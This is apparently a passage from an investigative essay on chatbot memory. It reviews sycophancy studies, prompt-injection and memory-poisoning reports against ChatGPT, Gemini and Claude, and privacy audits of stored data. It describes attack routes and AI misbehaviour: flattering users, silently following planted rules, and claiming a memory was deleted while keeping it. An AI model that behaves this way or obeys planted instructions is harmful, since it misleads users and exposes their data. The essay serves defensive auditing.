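The search began with Gemini 2.5 Pro generating a user's memories and pairing them with a question. Three other models answered, and a judge model scored how badly the memories distorted their replies. The software then wrote variations on the pairs that caused the worst failures, scored those, and repeated the process. Three more models were given the highest-ranked pairs to check that they caused failures there too. This check and the removal of near-duplicates cut the leakage cases from 875 to 251. Human reviewers then removed the unnatural ones.

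The check made the leakage cases harder. The average failure rate of five models was 15 percentage points higher on samples from after the check than on samples from before it. The check made little difference to the sycophancy cases, which models already failed at very high rates.

The scoring also raised the failure rates, because each model answered every leakage and sycophancy case three times and one bad answer counted as a failure. The paper's appendix gives the rates for a single answer, with medians of 28% for leakage and 87% for sycophancy. GPT-5.2, the best model on sycophancy, fails 59% of cases under three-answer scoring and 36% under single-answer scoring.

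PersistBench tests models only on cases found by searching for failures, so it is useful for comparing models but poorly suited to estimating how often they fail in everyday use. The paper argues that its sycophancy cases "approximate deployment risk", which is hard to reconcile with how the search chose them. Someone asking ordinary questions would very likely see far fewer failures, but PersistBench can't show how many.

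The study's control experiments are more useful for judging memory. With the memories removed, five models still failed about 30% of the sycophancy cases on average. That figure may be too high, because the judge still saw the memories and could penalise an answer for matching a belief the model had never read. In a separate check on 50 cases, replacing the memories with ones from other cases reduced sycophancy failure rates from between 59% and 100%, depending on the model, to between 6% and 42%. Relevant memories caused most of the failures, although the search probably exaggerated the size of the effect.

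The results also show that a model doesn't have to ignore memory to avoid leakage. GPT-4o leaked in only 13% of cases but failed to make full use of helpful memories in 53%. For Claude Opus 4.5, those rates were 18% and 2%. Filtering out memories that didn't closely resemble the question cut the average sycophancy rate from 88% to 14%, but it raised the failure rate on questions that needed memory from 20% to 97%.

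All of these tests simulated memory by pasting the notes into a system prompt based on ones that outsiders had extracted from chatbots. The judge agreed with a human only about 78% of the time on whether an answer failed, though it ranked the models much as people did.

### Two weeks of real conversations

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), a study from MIT and Penn State, used real chat histories. For two weeks, 38 US students took their everyday questions to a chatbot set up for the study. They sent an average of 90 queries each, on topics from statistics homework to anime.

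The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten everyday conflicts. They chose these from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask who was in the wrong, using only posts where readers had blamed the person asking. A reply counted as "agreement sycophancy" if it didn't hint that the user had done something wrong. Each model answered under four conditions: no history, unrelated synthetic conversations, a student's full transcript, and a memory profile condensed from that transcript.

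| Model | Sycophantic replies with no history | Change with full transcript, in points | Change with memory profile, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

A memory profile raised the share of cases in which Gemini sided with the user from 30% to roughly 75%. The transcript had a much smaller effect, even though it contained everything in the profile. One likely reason is that the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer. The researchers suspect that such instructions matter more than the facts about the user, but a run with the instruction and an empty profile could have tested this. Unrelated conversations also raised sycophancy, by 15 points for Llama and 9 for Gemini,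 so a test needs irrelevant text as a control.

The study's other measure, "perspective sycophancy", was the mirroring of political views. Two of the models explained policies on ten US political topics, with and without a student's transcript, and the student rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. On average the transcript made no significant difference. Mirroring increased only when the model could work out the student's politics, and then by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. By contrast, how accurately a model had read a student's personality made no significant difference to how often it agreed with them, so a model can apparently take someone's side in a quarrel without knowing them well.

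The study's political test used transcripts without memory profiles. The researchers did not enable the memory of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini but built a simple version of their own, and they acknowledge that the commercial ones may be more sophisticated. *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) blurs these details by describing the study as comparing models "with and without memory enabled" and attributing both kinds of sycophancy to memory.

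### The June 2026 finding on accuracy

In June 2026 Writer, a company that builds AI for businesses, reported in *How personalized context quietly degrades AI accuracy* that personal context can make models less accurate. The report summarises two papers by Writer's researchers, and the result about memory comes from *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026).

The researchers took 598 questions on science, medicine and morality. For each one, they simulated an earlier conversation in which a user insists on a plausible mistake. They passed that conversation to one of three memory services that developers can add to their apps, called Mem0, MemOS and Zep. Then they asked the original question, with whatever the service had remembered placed in front of it. These were GPT-5.2's scores:

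| What GPT-5.2 received | Correct on science and medicine | Correct on moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 87.9% | 94.8% |
| The full earlier conversation | 87.9% | 89.7% |
| Notes from Zep | 85.7% | 78.6% |
| Notes from MemOS | 86.3% | 62.3% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 85.7% | 55.7% |

With Mem0, the model did little better than guessing on the moral questions, which have two possible answers. Its accuracy on science and medicine fell by only about two points, so a general claim that memory lowers accuracy would overstate the loss on medical questions.

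Bensal and colleagues attribute most of the problem to the services' tendency to store the user's claim but not the chatbot's objection to it. When the simulated user admitted the mistake in the earlier conversation, the rate at which models switched to the wrong moral answer with Mem0 fell from 42% to 7%. Replacing Mem0's notes with a prose summary of both sides of the conversation cut the rate from 41% to 13%.

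ChatGPT could have a similar weakness. Rehberger found that in 2025 its profile included what users had typed in recent conversations, without ChatGPT's replies. If the nurse had insisted on a wrong dose and ChatGPT had corrected her, that part of the profile would have kept her messages but not the correction. Other parts may have recorded the correction, and the Writer study didn't test ChatGPT's memory.

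Memory also corrected mistakes when the simulated user had been right. Stored notes or the full transcript fixed 72% to 87% of the answers that models had first got wrong on moral questions, and stored notes fixed about 40% of those on science. The services pushed models towards whatever the user believed.

Writer's other paper, *The Price of Agreement* (2026), tested models on financial questions alongside an invented analyst's preferences that contradicted the right answer. Writer says accuracy fell less when the preferences came through a tool, as they might from a memory system, than when they were in the prompt. But with the tool, the models rarely mentioned the conflict, so a user would have had little warning that anything was wrong.

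Zep objected that memory had improved accuracy in some of the tables used as evidence against memory. On one set of moral judgments, GPT-5.2 scored 43.7% with no context and 51.8% with Zep's notes. Mem0's notes made almost no difference on the same questions. Zep has an obvious interest in this comparison, but the differing results are a reason to test each memory system separately.

### Studies that found little harm

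Kelley and Riedl (2026) report the most favourable results in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*. They gave nine models invented personas with traits such as age, job and personality. The personas didn't systematically make the models more sycophantic on factual questions, or consistently change how the models assigned blame in 250 Reddit disputes in which the user was at fault.

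The personas seemed to help on 250 requests for personal advice. A grader compared answers with and without a persona, and judged the personalised one more accepting of the user's view of the problem in only 27% of pairs, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the persona made no difference. The personalised answers were also usually warmer, so an answer can be warmer and still less accepting of the user's view.

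The personas did more harm in debates. When a user agreed or disagreed with the model's argument, the personalised reply was more open to the user's position in 70% of pairs. Neutral text had no such effect on the one model checked.

Kelley and Riedl's result on blame seems to contradict the MIT and Penn State study, which drew on the same Reddit forum. The two studies used different models and measured different things, but the difference in their instructions may matter more. Jain and colleagues told the models to personalise, while Kelley and Riedl didn't tell them what to do with the persona. If that explains the gap, a developer could reduce sycophancy a good deal by rewording the instructions that come with memory, without deleting anything about the user.

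A random persona also contains little about what the user thinks of the question at hand. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), working mainly at Meta, tested how much this matters. They wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to get a model to agree with a particular invented user. They ran 14 models on these messages with either that user's profile, someone else's profile, a long unrelated text about science and maths, or no added context.

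The matching profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile had little effect, and the science text lowered the rate slightly. OpenAI said in May 2025 that it had no evidence that memory broadly increases sycophancy. These results are some evidence that it does, at least when the profile fits the question.

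Of the studies here, this one comes closest to the design an auditor would want, because it had separate conditions for empty, irrelevant and relevant memory, enough questions to detect small effects, and a grader that took account of whether the user was right. Its 7-point difference is a better guide than PersistBench's 97% to how memory affects a typical model. But it doesn't measure how often the effect occurs in everyday use, as the paper notes, because the users were invented and the messages were meant to provoke agreement.

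The increase shrank to 2.4 points when a long science conversation came between the profile and the question. A short question at the start of a new chat, like the nurse's in June, is closer to the case without that conversation, where the increase was larger.

### Benchmarks of over-personalization

Several smaller benchmarks also compare answers with and without memory. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests whether chatbots bring up irrelevant facts, repeat themselves or flatter users. Adding a memory system lowered scores by 26% to 61%. Part of this drop was inevitable, because a model without memory has no stored facts to bring up at the wrong moment. For example, GPT-4o-mini without memory scored 99.94 out of 100 on one test of irrelevance.

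Memory systems that simply searched old conversations did less damage than those that built a profile of the user. If the same is true of consumer chatbots, Claude's original search tool was a safer design than the profiles ChatGPT was already building.

Two other benchmarks differ in whether the stored memory is true. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) places a false memory before a factual question, and all three models it tested became less accurate. *Memadapter* (2026) uses true, relevant memories, and accuracy still fell from 96.0% to 77.3%. The second result is more worrying for a company whose main safeguard is letting users correct their profiles, because the memories were already correct.

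The percentages in *Memadapter* exactly match a test of 75 questions in which 14 answers went from right to wrong and none went from wrong to right. A test that small can establish a large effect if it asks the same questions with memory on and off, but it would be poorly suited to detecting a rise from 5% to 10%.

### What developers could have run before release

None of these failure rates was measured by switching memory on and off in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The table shows what the five larger studies tested and how a developer could have run a similar test on its own product.

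| Study | Product or imitation | How a developer could have run it |
|---|---|---|
| Pulipaka and colleagues | Imitation, with invented notes in a system prompt | Use its real memory instructions and add ordinary cases |
| Jain and colleagues | Imitation, with profiles condensed from real chats | Recruit staff or volunteers and let its own software write the profiles |
| Bensal and colleagues | Commercial memory services, but none of the three chatbots | Feed the same conversations to its own memory system |
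| Kelley and Riedl | Imitation, with short invented personas | Run it unchanged |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Imitation, with invented profiles and conversations | Run it unchanged, as Meta's researchers did |

The papers behind most of these tests came out after the memory launches of 2024 and 2025, so the developers couldn't have downloaded the tests in time. But the methods rely only on things that were already available, such as exam questions, Reddit disputes and models good enough to grade answers. A basic comparison at the size worked out above needs fewer than a thousand answers.

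GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rates in PersistBench for both leakage and sycophancy, but its performance on moral questions fell almost to chance when it was given Mem0's notes. How well a model resists a user's stored beliefs seems to depend on the memory system as well as the model, so a developer would need to test again after changing either one.

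## Checking how the risk of planted memories was disclosed

Someone other than the user can also put text in a chatbot's memory. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, file or message, and the model treats them as legitimate. When those instructions make the model save a false fact or a rule in persistent memory, security researchers call the attack memory poisoning.

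Without persistent memory, a prompt injection usually affects only one conversation. Suppose the veterinary nurse asks a chatbot to summarise a drug supplier's web page, and the page contains a hidden instruction to praise the supplier. She gets a biased summary, but her next conversation is unaffected. If the hidden instruction instead adds a note to the chatbot's memory that she trusts this supplier, the note will still be there when she asks about sedatives in June, even if she has forgotten the page and the supplier has deleted it.

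The model is also likely to rely on the note more than it relied on the page. Developers train models to treat text from strangers, such as the claim on the page, with caution. Once the claim is in memory, it looks like something the nurse said about herself, and ChatGPT's software puts it in the system prompt. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, a co-lead of the security organisation's work on memory poisoning describes the problem as an agent that processes untrusted input and also "carries it forward".

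### Ten reports on ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude

Johann Rehberger wrote five of the ten reports below. Three concern ChatGPT: Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*, *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* and *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*. He covered Gemini in *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* and Claude in *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)*.

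The security company Tenable published an advisory, *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, and later a longer account, *HackedGPT*. Microsoft (2026) looked for attempts to plant memories in several assistants. The other two reports cover Anthropic's products. Luz (2026), in *Claudy Day*, examined the Claude website, and Cisco examined Claude Code, a programming tool that keeps its own memory files.

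| Published | Product | Finding | Company response | What remained open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | ChatGPT | Text in files, images and web pages could add saved memories or delete them all | OpenAI closed the report as a "Model Safety Issue" | Planting |
| Sep 2024 | ChatGPT for Mac | A planted memory could send later conversations to an outsider | OpenAI closed the leak route | Planting |
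| Feb 2025 | Gemini | A file could plant false memories | Google rated the risk low in likelihood and impact | Planting; Google might still fix it |
| 2025 | ChatGPT | Comments on a web page could plant memories and leak stored ones | No reply listed after 3 January 2025 | Planting and leaking |
| 2025 | ChatGPT | Injected text could leak the chat-history profile | No reply to requests for an update | Unclear; OpenAI was changing its checks |
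| Nov 2025 | ChatGPT | Seven weaknesses and techniques, including planted memories | OpenAI fixed some | Several still worked with GPT-5 |
| Feb 2026 | Several assistants | Over 50 memory-planting prompts from 31 companies | Microsoft added protections to its own Copilot | How many attempts worked |
| Mar 2026 | Claude | Hidden instructions could leak past conversations and memory | Anthropic fixed the injection flaw | Two related flaws, with fixes under way |
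| Apr 2026 | Claude | An image planted false facts in 5 of 10 tries | Anthropic closed the ticket as a safety issue | Planting |
| 2026 | Claude Code | A malicious code package could rewrite memory files | Anthropic took memories out of the system prompt | Anthropic leaves checking packages to users |

### OpenAI closed a leak but not the way in

In the attack Rehberger published in September 2024, a web page planted an instruction in memory that made ChatGPT copy everything the user typed from then on, and every reply, to a server he controlled. He had reported it in June. OpenAI's fix blocked the route the Mac app used to send the data out, but according to Embrace The Red, it did not stop memories from being planted.

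OpenAI was right to deal with the leak first, since stolen conversations are probably worse than a planted note. But a planted note can do harm without sending data out of the user's account, as in the example of the note that the nurse trusts a particular supplier.

OpenAI also had a sensible barrier between the web and memory. ChatGPT used a second model, which had no access to the user's memories, to read web pages. Tenable's researchers got the second model to pass instructions to ChatGPT, which then stored them. They demonstrated the planted memory with GPT-4o. They confirmed that several of their other attacks still worked with GPT-5, but didn't publish a GPT-5 version of this one.

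Tenable sent OpenAI the full report on 30 December 2024. Tenable's log shows six requests for a status update between January and mid-March, and no answer. By November 2025 the two companies had worked together to fix some of the weaknesses, but the account doesn't show whether OpenAI fixed memory planting.

Chat-history memory made leaks more serious. The 2024 attack exposed what a user typed after the memory was planted. Once ChatGPT kept a profile of past conversations in its system prompt, a prompt injection could also expose months of earlier chats, even without a planted memory. Rehberger demonstrated this in 2025 using a gap in OpenAI's link checks that he had reported the previous October. Chat-history memory didn't exist when he reported the gap, so OpenAI might reasonably have left it for later.

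### A safety issue missing from the safety documents

OpenAI closed the first report, saying that planted memories were a model safety issue and not a security vulnerability. Anthropic gave much the same answer in 2026. There is some logic to this, because security teams usually handle software faults that an engineer can repair, whereas a model that relies on the wrong text needs different training.

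If planted memories are a safety issue, though, the safety documents should cover them. OpenAI's GPT-4o system card, published three months after Rehberger's first report, doesn't mention them. Anthropic's October 2025 statement on its memory tests doesn't mention them either, although the tests of attempts to bypass safeguards may have included them.

Rehberger disagreed with the label as well. He argued in Embrace The Red that letting untrusted text change a user's profile damages the integrity of stored data, which is an ordinary security concern. I find that hard to dispute for ChatGPT's list of notes, since software could block changes to the list after the model has read an outside file, or require the user's approval first.

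Fudzilla, citing Ars Technica, reported that Google gave the low rating because the attack relied on tricking someone into summarising a malicious document, Gemini's memory had a limited effect on a session, and the method wasn't scalable. Rehberger acknowledged that Gemini also shows a notice when it saves something, so an alert user could delete the false entry.

Those reasons were fairly good in February 2025, when Gemini's memory was a list of saved facts available only to subscribers. They became weaker that August, when Gemini began learning from past chats by default. The research described in Schneier on Security's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* (2025) demonstrated 14 attack scenarios against Gemini assistants, delivered through routes such as emails, calendar invitations and shared documents. Permanent memory poisoning was one of its five classes of threat.

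### Comparable reports on Claude

Rehberger opened a new account for his 2026 test of Claude because his main one was full of conversations about hacking, which could have affected the result. He gave Claude Opus 4.7 an image containing false facts about the user, including that he was an astronaut at NASA. Claude stored them in five of ten tries. With only ten tries, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

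In every try, Claude's reasoning included either a warning about a possible injection or a doubt about whether storing the facts was appropriate, but half the time it stored them anyway. Requiring Claude to ask the user before saving anything it has doubts about might therefore have prevented all five failures. In his post on Gemini, Rehberger had recommended asking for confirmation.

As one precaution, Anthropic's instructions for the memory tool told Claude never to store commands word for word, and Rehberger found it harder to plant instructions than facts. He also considered Opus 4.6 and later models much harder to attack than earlier models. After Anthropic closed his ticket, he sent his work to an address it had suggested for problems with its models, but got no reply.

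The attack used a puzzle to lead the model towards the false facts. This fits OpenAI's observation in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation that con artists use on people. A filter that looks for suspicious phrases won't catch many such attacks.

Anthropic responded more fully to Cisco, whose researchers had used a malicious code package to rewrite Claude Code's memory files. When they asked the affected agent where to keep a secret key, it recommended the project's shared source code and gave no warning. Anthropic argued that users are responsible for the packages they install, but it also stopped placing memories in Claude Code's system prompt. Cisco thought this significantly reduced the problem, because the files no longer had the same authority as the tool's basic instructions.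 The change did not apply to the Claude chatbot.

### Businesses that planted recommendations

Microsoft's report is the best evidence that people other than researchers try to plant memories in AI assistants. Over 60 days, its security researchers checked links to AI assistants in email traffic. They found more than 50 different prompts, from 31 companies in 14 industries, written to make an assistant remember a company as a trusted or preferred source. Many were behind buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI.

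All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Some were in health or finance, where a biased recommendation could do harm. Website owners can easily add such a button with freely available tools, so Google's remark about scale seems too optimistic. However, Gemini wasn't among the assistants in Microsoft's examples of such links.

Microsoft counted attempts to plant memories, not how many succeeded. It wrote that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours in Copilot. The number of affected users could therefore be tiny. But the researchers looked only at links in emails, so they would have missed buttons that people found while browsing.

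Microsoft advises users to look through their saved memories and delete any they don't recognise. This works for memories shown in a list, but it wouldn't have helped with ChatGPT's hidden profile in 2025.

### Why ChatGPT agent launched without memory

OpenAI's clearest published statement on the subject is in the July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent. The company disabled memory at launch to reduce the risk of injections "attempting to exfiltrate data from memory", and said it might revisit the decision. The agent could browse websites and use the user's connected accounts, so it would process a lot of untrusted text while it had access to a lot of private information.

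The card also reports how often the agent resisted difficult prompt injection cases that OpenAI had collected. Operator, OpenAI's earlier browsing agent, had run on two different models.

| Type of attack | ChatGPT agent | Operator (o3) | Operator (4o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions or data theft, text browser | 99.5% | – | – |
| Irrelevant instructions, visual browser | 95% | 89% | 82% |
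| Theft of data already in the conversation | 78% | 80% | 75% |
| Theft of data the agent must first fetch | 67% | 75% | 58% |

These are success rates for the defence, so the attacks in the last two rows worked 22% and 33% of the time. OpenAI based the visual-browser cases on scenarios that its testers had found, which makes them harder than a typical web page. The new agent did worse than Operator with o3 on both theft tests, slightly on one and clearly on the other.

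The percentages cover the model alone. OpenAI also used automated monitors, asked users to confirm certain actions, and paused the agent on sensitive sites if the user looked away. It didn't publish a rate for the whole system, so readers can't tell how many of the successful attacks these safeguards would have stopped.

The test that produced the 78% figure is the closest to a test of memory theft. If memory had been on, the user's notes would have been in the conversation's context, like the data in that test. The model leaked such data in about a fifth of difficult cases, which was a good reason to keep the notes out, and OpenAI deserves credit for doing so and explaining why.

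None of the four tests measured whether memories could be planted. Disabling memory presumably prevented planting too, but OpenAI gave only theft as its reason. It withheld details of its testers' attacks to avoid helping future attackers. That is fair, but a single figure for how often an injection could write to memory would hardly have helped them.

### Agents that have memory

It is unclear whether OpenAI ever turned memory on for ChatGPT agent. The agent's release notes have entries for July and August 2025, and neither announces memory. OpenAI has since withdrawn the agent in favour of ChatGPT Work. OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT agent*, doesn't discuss memory and still refers readers to the July 2025 system card for the agent's prompt injection safeguards.

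On 29 September 2026, OpenAI introduced dots, always-on agents that have their own cloud computer, connect to a user's apps and keep working between conversations. According to release notes from a month later, a dot uses the same memory whether its owner reaches it by text message or in the app. This comes close to combining private notes, connected accounts and untrusted text in one system, which OpenAI had avoided in 2025.

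Neither entry gives results from injection tests with memory on. OpenAI reported that its own models and outside firms did extensive penetration testing of text messaging, trying to break into the system, but it didn't specify whether they tried to plant memories. A safety card for dots or ChatGPT Work should report how often outside text gets into memory and how often it changes what the agent does later.

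OpenAI's general injection tests have become more informative. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported that in August 2026, attacks hidden in content that agents processed succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and slightly less often against two related models. The test conditions differ too much to compare these results with the 2025 figures.

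Even a 3.77% success rate can matter when an agent has memory. If an agent encountered 20 such attacks, each with that chance of succeeding independently, there would be about a 54% chance that at least one worked. Without memory, the damage might be confined to one task, but a planted memory could affect every later task until someone noticed it. Most users will encounter far fewer than 20 well-made attacks, and many injections don't target memory, so this isn't an estimate of real harm.

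### MemHarmBench and tests across sessions

The most thorough recent test is *MemHarmBench*, which Wang, Feng and colleagues published in November 2026. They built 288 cases and ran each three times on four combinations of agent and model. In the first session, the agent encounters a planted rule while doing an office task. The testers check whether the rule is in memory, remove the original text, and open a new session with an ordinary request. In one example, a planted note makes the agent name the wrong company as the recipient of an expense payment, even though the record it was given has the right one.

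When a rule from outside content had stayed in memory, agents followed it in 59% to 76% of later tasks. In an average of 56% of these tasks, the agent followed the rule, completed the job and showed no sign of anything odd in how it worked. A user who checks only whether the expense summary is finished would miss the problem.

These figures exclude cases where the rule never got into memory, so they don't measure the overall chance of a successful attack. The first session also made the attack easier, because the agent's task included adopting a working convention and the testers allowed a second try if the agent hadn't stored the rule.

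A smaller experiment with images does give an overall rate. Claude Code, running Claude Haiku 5.5, stored a rule from a picture on a web page in 52.5% of tests. It later ranked the attacker's choice first in 40%, compared with 2.5% after a clean picture. This time the agent was exposed only once, and only its memory carried over.

Planted rules also lost their effect slowly. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues put four unrelated work sessions between planting a rule and testing it. Among cases where Claude Code had initially stored the rule, the share in which it followed the rule fell from 70% to 60% with GPT-5 and from 62.5% to 50% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

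The agent software affected the results more than the model did. Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Flash changed the main results by about 1 to 3 percentage points, while switching between the two agents, Claude Code and OpenClaw, changed them by 12.5 to 17 points. Wang and colleagues caution that the agents differ in their tools as well as in what they keep between sessions, so memory may not explain the whole gap. But injection scores for a model alone, like those in the ChatGPT agent card, could miss much of what determines whether a planted rule takes effect. MemHarmBench doesn't cover the consumer memory in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, so each would still need the two-session test.

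## Comparing privacy promises with what was stored

Private information can also end up in a chatbot's memory without an attacker, because users type it in. The launch posts discussed this risk more than any other. Between them, the companies promised that users control what the chatbot remembers, that it doesn't store sensitive details such as health unless asked, and that deletion works. These promises are easier to check than claims about flattery, because stored notes are text that someone can read and count.

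The wording below comes from the companies' posts and help pages, including Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* and *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps*.

| Promise | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 2024: "You're in control of ChatGPT's memory" | 2026: users can read, edit or delete every topic file | 2025: "You're in control over what information is stored" |
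| Sensitive details | 2024: OpenAI steers ChatGPT away from remembering them unless asked | 2026: off by default, and some never stored | 2026: Gemini "aims to avoid making proactive assumptions" about them |
| Deletion | Users must delete both the note and the chat it came from | Users must delete the memory itself | Deleting a chat also deletes the related activity record |

Google's promise about sensitive details covers only how Gemini uses them, so Gemini could store a note about a user's depression for years without breaking that promise.

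### Who decides what ChatGPT remembers

The best evidence on ChatGPT comes from *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the ACM Web Conference. It uses data from 80 regular ChatGPT users, recruited through the crowdsourcing site Prolific, who had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. The participants obtained copies of their data from OpenAI under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and donated them. These exports recorded each use of the "bio" tool, which saves memories, so the researchers could match every saved memory to the message that triggered it. They found 2,050 memories, from 65 of the 80 participants.

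The researchers searched the messages that triggered the memories for words such as "remember", "store" and "forget" to find out who had initiated each memory. Only 84 messages, or 4%, contained an explicit request. ChatGPT had created the other 1,966 memories on its own. Only 25 people had ever made a request, and the other 40 had memories saved without asking for any.

The trigger words listed in the paper are English, and 30 of the 65 people mostly wrote in other languages, so the search may have missed some requests. But Zaman and Hoque's *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports almost the same result from a larger group of users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Their search included phrases in Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowed for typos, and found explicit requests behind 4.6% of memory updates.

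ChatGPT saved nearly all the memories in both studies without being asked to. This contradicts the April 2025 update at the top of OpenAI's announcement page, which described saved memories as ones "you've asked it to remember". It is consistent with the original announcement on the same page, which explained that ChatGPT could "pick up details itself".

In practice, users control memory mostly by checking the list afterwards and deleting entries. ChatGPT's "memory updated" notice should help with this, but it didn't appear every time when Zaman and Hoque tried the feature.

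People whom users talk about have even less control. In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella examined 12,112 saved memories from 766 users, apparently from the same donated data as Zaman and Hoque. Of these memories, 703 identified someone other than the user, such as a child, an ex-partner or a coworker. If the veterinary nurse complains to ChatGPT about a colleague's drinking, the colleague has no settings page that shows what ChatGPT saved.

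### How much sensitive information ChatGPT saved

Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o label each memory using the GDPR's definitions. The GDPR defines personal data as any information that relates to an identifiable person, including a name or an employer, and gives extra protection to "special categories" such as health, religion and political opinions. They also had GPT-4o look for mental states, meaning what a person wants, feels, believes or intends. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

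| Content | Memories, of 2,050 | Users, of 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | about 574 (28%) | about 59 (91%) |
| Special-category data | about 144 (7%) | about 35 (54%) |
| Health data, part of the row above | about 88 (4%) | about 23 (35%) |
| Mental states | about 1,066 (52%) | about 63 (97%) |

CJR reported that 28% of the memories contained information that EU law classifies as sensitive, but the correct figure is 7%. Many of the other memories in the 28% contain nothing more sensitive than a name. Nearly three-quarters of the memories in the 52% record a desire, which can be as ordinary as a preference, so that figure is less alarming than it sounds. But some are intimate, such as one that says the user "has been feeling lonely at times, despite having friends and family".

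OpenAI's promise made an exception for details that users explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember. The paper doesn't break down the sensitive memories by who initiated them, but even if all 84 requests had concerned special-category data, ChatGPT would have saved about 60 such memories unprompted. If requests were as rare for sensitive memories as for other memories, the number would be closer to 138.

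These counts are rough. Two of the researchers labelled 100 English memories by hand and agreed with each other 88% of the time, but with GPT-4o only 74% of the time on average. Errors at that rate could greatly raise or lower the total for a category as small as 7%. There is little doubt about some cases, such as a memory in Italian recording that the user has rheumatoid arthritis.

The sample was also small, nearly three-quarters male, and almost entirely from the US and Europe. It covers only saved memories, so it doesn't show what ChatGPT put in its hidden chat-history profile. OpenAI had promised only to "steer" ChatGPT away from sensitive details, but the memories of about a third of these users contained health information, which suggests that the steering was weak.

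### The September 2026 health audit

Zaman and Hoque looked specifically at health. In February 2026, 1,057 people recruited through the crowdsourcing site Clickworker donated 179,057 conversations. Zaman and Hoque used Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, to label the health information in the conversations and in 7,051 memory records from 766 of the participants. Each record seems to combine all the memories saved in one conversation, which would explain why Garimella counted many more.

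The audit reports health disclosures in 2,899 memory records, or 41%, compared with 21% of conversations. Its own risk scores contradict the 41% figure, which casts doubt on the apparent tendency of ChatGPT to pick out health information to remember. The model gave 5,760 memory records the lowest score, meaning no personal health data. That leaves only 1,291 records, so at least 1,608 of those counted as health disclosures also received the lowest score.

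Most of the confusion probably comes from the largest category, which covers age, gender and occupation given as background to a medical question. From a short memory such as "User is a 34-year-old teacher", the model can't determine whether the user asked a medical question. Going by the risk scores, about 18% of memory records and 21% of conversations contained health information, and the share at high or extreme risk was 3.6% in both. These figures don't support Zaman and Hoque's conclusion that memory disproportionately retains high-risk details.

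The model also had instructions to assume that any symptom or drug was the user's own unless the user said otherwise, so it could have counted the nurse's question about a sedative for a dog as her own health information. Two researchers checked 200 of the model's labels and judged 94% correct, but their check might not have caught a rule that was too broad.

The audit is more convincing about what happens to health details after ChatGPT saves them. If someone asks about a cough, ChatGPT may save that they have a persistent cough and keep that memory after they recover. Garimella found 23 memories containing medical records, some with drug names and doses, and a database password that a student had entered while getting homework help. Storing passwords is a clear failure even if there are only a few, but the totals are provisional because the analysis took only a few hours and AI did most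 of it.

Remembering health details can also be useful. In Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025), OpenAI's personalization lead, Christina Wadsworth Kaplan, said she asked ChatGPT which vaccinations she needed for a trip. A nurse had suggested four, and ChatGPT recommended a fifth because of lab results she had uploaded earlier. Many users would want that, but OpenAI's 2024 wording required an explicit request to remember health details, and uploading lab results isn't obviously such a request.

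According to Dash and colleagues, OpenAI's help page still said in January 2026 that the company trained ChatGPT not to proactively remember sensitive information. By October, OpenAI was instead warning users that sensitive information "can appear in Memory if you share it". The warning describes the product more accurately, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to anything an auditor could test.

### How a deleted memory can come back

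*Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook*, by Miranda Bogen, describes tests of memory deletion by her team at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US nonprofit. Sometimes a chatbot deleted a memory on request. At other times it suggested that the memory was gone, then revealed under further questioning that it still had the information and was suppressing it. CJR dates the finding to July 2025.

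Bogen didn't give the number of attempts or the steps the team followed. *It's (Getting) Personal* (Sampson and Bogen, 2025), a brief on personalization that she and a colleague had published that May, doesn't include the tests either. A reader who tried to reproduce the result with ChatGPT commented under the essay that it hadn't worked. The tests are therefore reasonable evidence that deletion could fail, but they don't show how often.

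A chatbot's claim to be suppressing a memory is also weak evidence, since models can invent explanations of how they work. Stronger evidence would be the chatbot mentioning, in a new conversation, a deleted fact that the user hadn't typed again, because a copy would almost certainly have to exist somewhere.

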